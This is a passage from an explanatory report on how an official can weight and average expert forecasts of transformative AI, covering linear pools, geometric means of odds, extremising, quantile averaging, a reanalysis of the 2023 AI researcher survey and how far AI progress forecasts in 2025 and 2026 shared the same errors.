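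The second aim requires much more data. With *K* forecasts and *T* past observations, where *T* is larger than *K*², the estimation cost of matching the best forecaster grows in proportion to

log(K)/T

while the cost of finding the best combination grows in proportion to

K log(1 + T/K)/T

With five forecasts and 100 observations, the formulas give about 0.016 and 0.15, so the value for the more ambitious aim is roughly nine times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide because the formulas leave out constants.

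Qian and colleagues also dispute that a simple average is always safe. Suppose one forecaster uses the true relationship between a predictor and the outcome, and another always forecasts the historical average. If the predictor accounts for half of the variation in the outcome, then with plenty of data the simple average of the two forecasts has a squared error 25% higher than the better forecast. They suspect that simple averages look robust in published studies partly because researchers have already removed the bad forecasts. Professional forecasters also do some of this screening before they answer a survey. When an official collects AI forecasts from blogs, surveys and company statements, no one has screened them in this way.

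### Whether tests can tell the difference

Many comparisons find no statistically significant difference between estimated and equal weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that such tests often miss a real difference. In one of its simulations the best weight was 0.25, so equal weights were clearly wrong. Half the observations were used to estimate the weights and half to check the forecasts. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, or 250 years of a quarterly survey, the test detected the difference less than half the time.

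A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak support for equal weights, because a short record would often produce it even if estimated weights were better. It is also weak support for estimated weights, since a gain too small to detect in 250 years of quarterly data is unlikely to matter much to an official. Averages often have lower errors in practice because estimating weights introduces error, not because the tests have low power.

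Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to fitting each forecasting model first and estimating the weights afterward. They recommend fitting the models and weights together, which eliminated the puzzle in their example with daily stock returns. The official can't do this with people's published forecasts, which have no parameters to refit.

### When unequal weights win

Estimated weights are most likely to beat a simple average when forecasters differ a lot in skill, have long records and work in stable conditions. The break-even table shows how much the difference in skill matters. If the weaker forecaster has twice the error variance of the stronger one, eight past forecasts may be enough for estimated weights to do better.

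Dropping forecasts is often better than fine-tuning their weights. Elliott and Liao found that, when forecasters are equally accurate, a simple average does worst in a pool that mixes independent forecasts with a group of near-copies. They simulated such a pool, with two independent forecasts, three almost identical ones and 100 past observations. Averaging all five gave a mean squared error of 1.66, estimating all the weights gave 1.56, and searching for the best subset to average gave 1.52, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.50. When they drew the correlations at random, there was no reason to drop any forecast and the full average did best, with an error of 1.49. Searching for a subset raised the error only slightly, to 1.51, while estimating the weights raised it to 1.53.

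A compromise is to estimate the weights and then move them partway back towards equality, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the illustration, an official who estimated a weight of 0.80 and shrank it by half would use 0.65. The table gives the expected error variance for each approach, again assuming normally distributed errors.

| Resolved past forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated weight | Halfway between |
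|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Going halfway starts to beat equal weights after about eight past forecasts instead of 20. With only five it still loses.

Limits on the weights can have a similar effect. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, returned to the European Central Bank's survey and calculated optimal weights that had to be positive and add up to one. They found this workable even with many forecasters, because the limits act as a form of shrinkage.

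Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to avoid the estimation problem. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) keeps the pooled forecast but corrects it using patterns in its past errors. If the average has been too low several times in a row, the method raises the next one. According to the paper, correcting one average takes less estimation than correcting every forecaster separately. The method might suit AI surveys if their medians keep missing in the same direction, but it needs several rounds of comparable questions.

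Another approach updates the weights after every outcome. *From Many Models, One* (2025) studies methods of this kind for economic forecasting. In the standard version, everyone starts with equal weights, and a forecaster's weight is then proportional to

e^(−η × total loss so far)

where the loss is a score such as the Brier score and η sets how quickly the weights respond. Suppose two people have total Brier scores of 2.0 and 2.6 after ten questions. With η = 1, their weights are 0.65 and 0.35. The attraction is a mathematical guarantee that limits how far the combination can fall behind the best individual forecaster, without assuming that anyone's forecasts are unbiased.

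*The Simulacrum* (2026) avoids the shortage of real data by training a neural network on simulated series. These mix two standard types of statistical model in known proportions, so the network can learn to recover the right weights. This approach is promising for ordinary time series. To use it for transformative AI, someone would first have to simulate realistic histories of its arrival, and disagreement about what those histories would look like is why the forecasts differ.

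### Skill weights for AI forecasts

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody has a record of forecasting its arrival correctly. Each year without it gives only a little evidence about which forecasters are better. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 2% chance of arriving in a given year and another gives 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given 98% to what happened and the second had given 95%. The ratio is only 1.03, which is far too close to 1 to show who is better.

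Skill weights for long-range AI forecasts therefore have to come from short-range questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. The case for weighting by skill is that AI forecasters probably differ more in skill than the economists in the US survey, who forecast for a living. Most of the 421 people in the survey of forecasts for 2025 were early in their AI careers. Short-range questions also resolve every year, so forecasters' track records are growing.

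For now, the records are short. The survey questions described earlier number only eight, all from a single year. That is less than half of the 20 needed to break even in the illustration, which had only two forecasters. With 421 forecasters and eight outcomes, a regression could not identify a unique set of optimal weights. Picking the top scorers doesn't avoid the problem, because some people will do well by luck. If 421 people answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, one or two of them would probably get every answer right.

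A reliable short-range record might not carry over to long-range questions, and nobody has been able to test this for transformative AI. Predicting next year's benchmark scores takes close knowledge of current models and a sense of how long a trend will continue. Predicting when AI will do most office work also takes a view on how quickly companies will adopt it and what might slow adoption, so someone could be excellent at one and poor at the other. Even at short range, past success doesn't guarantee future success. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, soon found her time-horizon forecast for 2026 too low.

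The official can still work out how sure they need to be that the short-range ranking carries over to long-range forecasts before using a given weight. Suppose the variances of 1 and 1.5 in the illustration describe two people's short-range forecasts. If the same difference holds at long range, giving the better forecaster a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.50 lowers the variance from 0.93 to 0.88. If the ranking reverses, the same weight raises the variance to 1.08, a loss three times as large as the gain. If these are the only two possibilities, the official needs to be more than 75% sure that the ranking carries over to justify a weight of 0.70, but only 63% sure to justify 0.60. If the alternative is that both people are equally good at long range, about 50% is enough to justify 0.70.

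An official who seriously doubts that the ranking carries over should keep the weights close to equal.

Equal weights are the sensible starting point for forecasts of the same event, once the official has removed unsuitable ones. The official should remove a forecast only for a reason they could write down before seeing the numbers, such as that it predicts a different event, is outdated or copies another forecast. Otherwise it is too easy to drop forecasts because they look surprising. If some forecasters have long records on similar questions, the official can give them modestly more weight and report the equal-weight result as well. Weights can also come from judgement instead of past scores, as when forecasters weigh several models of AI timelines.

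The choice of weights may also make little difference. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel are obvious candidates for extra weight, but their conditional median date for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts'. Changing the weights can therefore move the average of the two dates by at most three years, while removing the condition moves the experts' date by about seven.

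## Choosing how to average probabilities and arrival dates

Even when every forecaster gets equal weight, a "simple average" of probabilities can mean several things. The official could average the probabilities or the odds they imply. For forecasts of a date, the official could average either the probabilities that forecasters give for a particular year or the years they give for a particular probability. Some of these choices barely affect the result, but others can turn a 42% chance into a 1% chance.

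### Three averages of a probability

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), it is still the usual choice in most applications. The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even.

The geometric mean of odds works on odds instead of probabilities. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% is odds of 1/9. With *n* forecasts, the official multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

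o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n),  p = o/(1 + o)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or "log odds".

For middling probabilities the method hardly matters. Two forecasts of 60% and 50% give 55% either way, to within a tenth of a point. The methods separate when someone gives a probability close to 0 or 100%, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows with two pairs of forecasts:

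| Forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

Between the first pair and the second, one forecaster becomes ten times more sceptical. The linear pool falls by less than half a point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two-thirds. (With only two forecasts, the median equals the linear pool.)

This sensitivity helps if the sceptic knows something the other forecasters don't. Adamczewski warns that it is only advisable if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value, and they may be overconfident. Telling a well-founded 0.1% from a well-founded 1% would take hundreds of resolved forecasts, and nobody has that many on transformative AI.

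### What each average assumes

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, show that both means minimise a distance from the stated forecasts, but they measure the distance in opposite directions. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the expected extra penalty, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for forecasting *q* when the true probability is *p*. It isn't symmetric. The penalty is 0.07 for forecasting 10% when the true probability is 1%, and 0.14 for forecasting 1% when the true probability is 10%.

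Suppose the forecasts are q₁ to qₙ and the official wants a single *p* as close to them as possible. Treating *p* as the truth means minimising the sum of D(p, qᵢ). Setting the slope to zero gives

Σ [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ))] = 0

so the log odds of *p* must be the average of the forecasters' log odds, which is the geometric mean of odds. Treating each forecast as the truth means minimising the sum of D(qᵢ, p) instead. The slope is then zero when

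Σ (p − qᵢ) / (p(1 − p)) = 0

and *p* is the ordinary mean.

Hess and Levine also describe a situation in which the ordinary mean is the best estimate. If each expert has watched a separate set of trials and reports how often the event occurred, the mean, weighted by the number of trials, is the value that makes the reports most likely. An expert who saw 1 success in 100 and another who saw 10 in 100 have together seen 11 in 200, or 5.5%. Forecasters of transformative AI have no such trials to count, so this doesn't settle the matter for them. (The same distances can also be used to repair forecasts that contradict each other.)

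A different argument for the linear pool fits AI better. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of the event is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, which is again 5.5%. AI forecasters often disagree this way. Some think automated research leads quickly to general ability, while others think it needs years of new data. They can't both be right, and an official who can't tell which side is right should average their probabilities.

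The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose forecasters at 1% and 10% both see a benchmark result that they consider three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by three, moving to 2.9% and 25%, and the geometric mean of odds moves from 3.2% to 9.1%. Applying the evidence directly to the pooled 3.2% also gives 9.1%. Statisticians call a method with this property "externally Bayesian". The linear pool gives 14.0% if the forecasters update before averaging and 14.9% if the evidence is applied to their average. The property is attractive, but a discrepancy of one point is acceptable if the forecasters hold rival theories.

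### Extremising

Extremising means pushing an average away from 50%, towards 0 or 100%. The usual formula raises the odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84% and an average of 30% becomes 16%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving the average away from 50% can improve it even when no individual forecaster made a mistake.

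One reason is that the probability scale is bounded. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a person can overshoot by at most one point but undershoot by up to 99. Suppose two people err by 2 in log odds, in opposite directions. They report 99.9% and 93.1%, and the linear pool is 96.5%. The geometric mean of odds recovers the 99%, and with many forecasters so does the median.

The other reason affects all three averages. Careful forecasters know they lack some evidence, so they stay closer to 50% than they would if they had it all. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and five forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each reports 60%, which is odds of 1.5. Someone with all five pieces would multiply the five ratios, getting odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and a probability of 88%. But if all five forecasters had read the same piece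 of evidence, the right answer would still be 60%.

Baron and colleagues tested extremising in the first year of a tournament on international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The tournament had 1,973 forecasters, and the test used 80 questions with two possible answers. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise and found the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score.

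| Forecasters | Average used | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Extremising cut the scores by 9% to 29%. The median beat the mean in both groups before extremising, but the mean beat the median afterwards. The less expert half needed more extremising, as the theory predicts for people who are missing more of the evidence.

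These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose *a* on the same questions they scored. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50% and extremising would have made the forecast worse. Overfitting was probably slight, though, because they fitted only one number, and dropping any single question barely changed it. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also uses a single parameter, which multiplies the average log odds, and applies the method to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. In the tournament data, working in log odds seemed to do slightly better than extremising the mean.

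The case for extremising weakens as forecasters share more information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be read as one about loans. Two experts each see the records of two past loans and estimate the chance that the next borrower defaults. Before seeing any records, they consider every default rate equally likely. An expert who sees two defaults then estimates 75%, and one who sees one default estimates 50%.

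| Experts' forecasts | Simple average | Best forecast if all four loans differ | Best forecast if they share one loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

With one shared loan, the average in the first row needs less extremising, and the average in the second row needs to move toward 50% instead of away from it.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also object to using 50% as the starting point. What forecasters have in common before they look at their own evidence is a base rate, and the push should be away from that. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 30% forecast already reflects evidence of rain. If two forecasters each say 30% on separate evidence, the combined log odds should count the base rate once and each person's evidence once:

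L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀)

where L₀ is the log odds of the base rate. The answer is 62%. Extremising away from 50% with *a* = 2 would give 16%, moving the forecast in the wrong direction.

Both objections apply strongly to AI. Forecasters mostly study the same public benchmarks and the same time-horizon chart, and they don't agree on a base rate for transformative AI. The small record so far doesn't support extremising either. On the 2025 survey's three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, extremising with *a* = 2 would have worsened the mean Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29 by pushing a 30% forecast down to 16% for an event that happened. Three events are too few to establish whether extremising helps overall, but they show how it worsens the score when the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

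Recent theory supports the opposite adjustment for someone who wants protection against the worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) studies how to combine median forecasts of a quantity with fixed limits, such as a benchmark score, when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. It assumes only that each extra forecaster's information is worth no more when others' information is already known. The safest rule gives the average of the *n* medians a weight of 1/*n* and gives the rest to the midpoint of the range. For a benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, five forecasters with an average of 80% would produce a combined forecast of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50, or 56%. Few officials would want this rule, since it discards most of what the forecasters agree on, but it shows that the right direction of adjustment depends on facts about the forecasters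 that an official usually lacks.

### Averaging by year or by probability

There are two ways to average several forecasters' cumulative curves. Averaging by probability fixes a year *t*, reads each forecaster's probability for that year and takes the mean. This is the linear pool applied year by year:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n

Averaging by year fixes a probability θ, such as 50%, finds the year at which each curve reaches it and takes the mean of those years:

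T(θ) = (T₁(θ) + … + Tₙ(θ))/n

Statisticians call this quantile averaging. An official who averages two published median dates is doing it at a single probability, perhaps without realising.

Suppose one forecaster's curve is centred on 2030 and another's on 2050. Both are bell-shaped with a standard deviation, or spread, of three years.

| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|
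| Shape | Two peaks, at 2030 and 2050 | One peak, at 2040 |
| Mean date | 2040 | 2040 |
| Spread | 10.4 years | 3 years |
| Chance of arrival by 2033 | 42% | 1% |
| Chance of arrival between 2035 and 2045 | 5% | 90% |

The spread in the first column follows from a formula that Wang and colleagues give. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Here that is 9 + 100 = 109, and the square root of 109 is 10.4 years. Averaging years leaves out the variance of the means, so the result would have the same three-year spread whether the forecasters had chosen 2039 and 2041 or 2030 and 2130.

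Averaging years also puts 90% of the probability in 2035 to 2045, a period to which each forecaster gave only about 5%. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the forecasters disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compare the two methods for epidemic forecasts in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*. The linear pool keeps the disagreement because it treats each forecast as a possible future. Quantile averaging instead treats the forecasts as noisy copies of one true distribution, so high and low forecasts should cancel. They recommend choosing the method whose assumption fits the forecasts, especially when no outcomes are available to test the methods. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* draws the same distinction.

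The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Wang and colleagues point out that the linear pool can be poorly calibrated even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. When such forecasters disagree, their linear pool is too spread out. Quantile averages are never wider than the linear pool, and *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argued for them using forecasts of US growth and inflation.

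But the extra spread is useful when forecasters are overconfident, as they often are. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods in 49 studies, in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities whose true values the organisers knew. The paper tested whether the true values fell in each part of the stated ranges as often as they should. Only 26% of the individual experts passed. Quantile averages failed the test, at the 5% level, in 28 of the 49 studies. Equal-weight linear pools failed in two, and a perfectly calibrated method would be expected to fail in two or three by chance. However, the linear pools gave much wider ranges.

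The linear pool is the better default for transformative AI because forecasters disagree about how AI development works, and the official needs to know about that disagreement. In the illustration, a government that averaged years would see a 1% chance of arrival by 2033, although one of its two advisers put that chance at 84%.

Averaging years also has the practical problem that some forecasters may have no year to average. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the event never happens, for example, has a curve that never reaches 90%.

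The geometric mean of odds also does badly on narrow curves. In the same illustration, the forecaster centred on 2050 gives arrival by 2033 a chance of less than one in a hundred million. The other forecaster gives it 84%, but the pooled chance is only about 0.02%. The extremely low forecast that pulls the result down probably reflects the bell curve someone fitted to the forecaster's view more than anything the forecaster believes.

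With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. For example, if more than half of the forecasters give at least a 30% chance of arrival by 2040, the median probability for 2040 is at least 30%. This means those forecasters' curves reach 30% by 2040, so the median year for 30% is 2040 or earlier. The median is also little affected by extreme answers, which makes it useful for large surveys. However, medians taken question by question can contradict each other even when every respondent is consistent.

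### The 2023 survey of AI researchers, reanalysed

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey shows how much these choices matter in practice. Its forecasts are now out of date, but Adamczewski reanalysed the responses in 2024 and tested each step between the raw answers and the published curve.

Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half estimated probabilities for given years, and the other half estimated years for given probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities at each year.

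Replacing the gamma curves with curves that passed through all three of each respondent's points hardly changed the pooled result, even though more than 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. The fitting method minimised squared errors in probability, which treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

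Switching from the mean to the median had a large effect. The raw answers from respondents who were given years show why without curve fitting. The table includes "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Event | Mean probability | Median probability | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% | 0% to 50% |
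| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| Full automation of labour within 10 years | 6% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Full automation of labour within 20 years | 12% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| Full automation of labour within 50 years | 25% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

For full automation of labour within 20 years, the mean probability is about one in eight, six times the median, because a minority gave high probabilities and most people gave very low ones. An official reading only the median would treat the possibility as negligible. In later years the median rises above the mean, because most people eventually come close to certainty while a minority still doubts. The median curve therefore suggests more certainty than the mean curve. Adamczewski preferred the median, but with very low confidence that it was an improvement, mainly because taking the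 median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability.

The other averages did not work. Averaging years failed because a few people gave enormous numbers. For a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds failed because many people answered 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the mean zero, a single 100% makes it infinite, and having both makes it undefined.

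A possible fix is winsorising, which replaces the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends on an arbitrary limit. With forecasts of 0%, 10% and 50%, raising the zero to 1% gives a geometric mean of odds of 9.4%, raising it to 0.1% gives 4.6%, and raising it to 0.01% gives 2.2%. In the survey, Adamczewski found that the geometric mean roughly matched the linear pool only after replacing everything below about 10% or above about 90%. That is a severe correction, given that the survey asked half the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

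The wording of the questions mattered at least as much as the averaging. When people were given probabilities and asked for years, their median answer put a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Those given years and asked for probabilities put the chance within 20 years at only 30%, and at 50% within 40 years. Averaging cannot determine which half's answers reflected what researchers actually thought.

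Adamczewski also pooled HLMI with full automation of labour, arguing that they are nearly the same event described in terms of tasks and of occupations. The resulting curve can be compared with those from the original method:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
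| Both events, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 mostly because of the added second question, since the mean and the median give similar 50% dates for each question separately. But the combined 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date for either event alone. Averaging probabilities could not have produced this result, which occurs because taking the median discards the doubters' forecasts.

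Pooling the two questions is defensible if the gap between them is only an effect of wording. It also prevents people from quoting whichever date suits them, and Adamczewski found that six of the seven papers that cited either result mentioned only HLMI. For the official it would be a mistake, because a date of 2073 hides a gap of about 60 years between the answers to the two wordings, and that gap is evidence of how unsettled the researchers' views were.

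### A rule for each kind of forecast

The official can choose a method by looking at what the forecasters supplied.

| What the forecasters supplied | Default | When to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, such as benchmark scores or revenue | Mean | Use the median if a few answers are wild |
| Probabilities between about 10% and 90% | Linear pool | Use the median if some answers look like mistakes |
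| Probabilities near 0 or 100%, with good evidence behind them | Geometric mean of odds | Use the linear pool if the evidence is doubtful or anyone answered exactly 0 or 100% |
| Probabilities based on rival theories | Linear pool | Change the weights if one theory is clearly more plausible |
| Whole curves over dates | Linear pool at each year | Average years only if the forecasters share a theory and differ by noise |
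| Median dates alone | Median of the dates | Ask for at least two more points on each curve |

The official should extremise a group's forecast only if they have resolved forecasts from the same group on similar questions and reason to think its members hold different information. Forecasts of transformative AI meet neither condition. If two reasonable methods give very different answers, the official should report both, since the difference usually means a few forecasters hold extreme views or the group has split into camps.

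The official should also publish the range of individual forecasts next to the pooled curve. Adamczewski considered this one of the most important changes to the survey's presentation and was far more confident about it than about preferring the median to the mean. The published graphs showed a band around the mean curve that casual readers could mistake for the spread of opinion. The band showed only how precisely the survey had measured the mean, and it was narrow because there were thousands of respondents. The middle half of the individual curves covered a much wider range, from 1% to 60% for 2048, where the pooled median was 20%.

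With only five or six forecasters, the official doesn't need a band and can draw every curve. In the example of the two advisers, a reader would then see that neither expects 2040.

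## Testing how far forecasts share the same errors

Before relying on a pooled forecast, the official needs to know how much error the individual forecasts share, because averaging does not remove errors common to all of them.

### What a correlated group is worth

Suppose *n* unbiased forecasters predict the same quantity. Each has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of every variance and covariance, divided by n². There are *n* variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so

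V = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If *r* is positive, V never falls below rs², however many forecasters join. Each error has a part common to everyone, with variance rs², and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)s², and averaging shrinks only the personal part.

The average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to V gives the effective number of forecasts, which is how many independent forecasts would be as informative as the correlated ones:

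m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out this limit on the value of dependent sources in 1985.

| Correlation *r* | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6 between forecasters' errors, ten forecasts are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.7. If each forecaster typically misses by 10 points, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical miss to 8.0 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 7.8.

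Adding one outsider who is as accurate as each of the original ten, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would help far more than adding those 90 people. If the official gives half the weight to the group's average and half to the outsider, instead of weighting all eleven people equally, the typical miss falls to 6.4 points. Even if the outsider's error variance were 50% higher, the typical miss would fall to 7.3 points.

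*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined an ensemble of 28 disease forecasting models. The ensemble cut a baseline error by 34%, whereas averaging would have cut it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The models belonged to a few families, and error correlations within a family were often above 0.95. Bias in the individual models probably explains some of the gap too.

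The formula leaves out bias, because a correlation only measures how errors vary together around their averages. If the ten forecasters above are also 5 points too low on average, their mean squared error rises from 64 to 89. The official therefore has to check for bias as well as correlated errors.

### The record on AI progress

The best evidence that AI forecasters share errors is the record of 2025 and 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a member of the LEAP panel, with outcomes.

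LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public, so their forecasts can be compared to see whether they made the same mistakes. The FrontierMath medians below come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The expert median for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000, one of which had been solved.

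| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
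| AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps to, by 2027 | 10% | similar to experts | similar to experts | AI solution published in September 2026 |

Most of the experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath. At least three-quarters of them gave a median forecast of 37.5% or less for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. By September 2026, the score had also passed what at least three-quarters of them expected for the end of 2030.

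On LiveCodeBench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the experts' median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks in percentages. The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the time-horizon survey opened on 20 April 2026, and by 8 May, while panellists were still answering, METR had measured one of 3 hours 6 minutes.

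Forecasts about mathematics were off by the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This was about 28 years before the median date.

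LEAP's 10% for the same kind of event is harder to judge. Many panellists with low forecasts pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award. They thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 leading forecasters still gave a 5% chance for that year.

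Revenue forecasts were too low as well. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland co-wrote, projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

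This record makes the shared error look somewhat larger than it is. A forecast for 2030 can prove too slow in 2026, but it can't prove too fast until 2030, so nearly all the errors found early are forecasts that were too slow. Questions whose dates have already passed are a fairer test. On those, LEAP was too low for FrontierMath, while the 421 people in the 2025 survey did well on most benchmarks. They expected 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and the outcome was 1.13. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified. Company leaders also expected some advances too early. According to Todd, things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

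Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is weak evidence of skill, because that is an easy forecast to get right over 18 months. But it does mean that the error they shared was limited to what AI systems can do and what AI companies earn. An official who adjusted every component forecast by the same amount to predict faster change would make some accurate ones wrong.

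### Where the shared errors come from

Survey organisers give all their respondents the same starting figures. LEAP's panellists saw a best FrontierMath score of 19%, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 31%. Respondents to the other survey saw a best score of 2% at first and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Their median forecast was 40%, which was almost exactly right, even though they had answered months earlier than LEAP's panellists. They also expected faster progress in general, so the higher starting figure may explain only part of the difference between the two medians.

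Another of LEAP's starting figures was out of date. Panellists forecasting the share of American work hours that involve generative AI saw a baseline of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version put the share at between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Most forecasters expected about 4% at the end of 2025, roughly the midpoint estimate for a year earlier, but the outcome was 5.7%. The outdated revenue figure in the 2025 survey had the same effect.

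Forecasters also tend to assume that past rates of change will continue. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewee expects driverless cars to make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, which he explains roughly continues the current yearly doubling. This method is sensible, but when growth speeds up, everyone who uses it will forecast too low at the same time. Todd describes a similar problem. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

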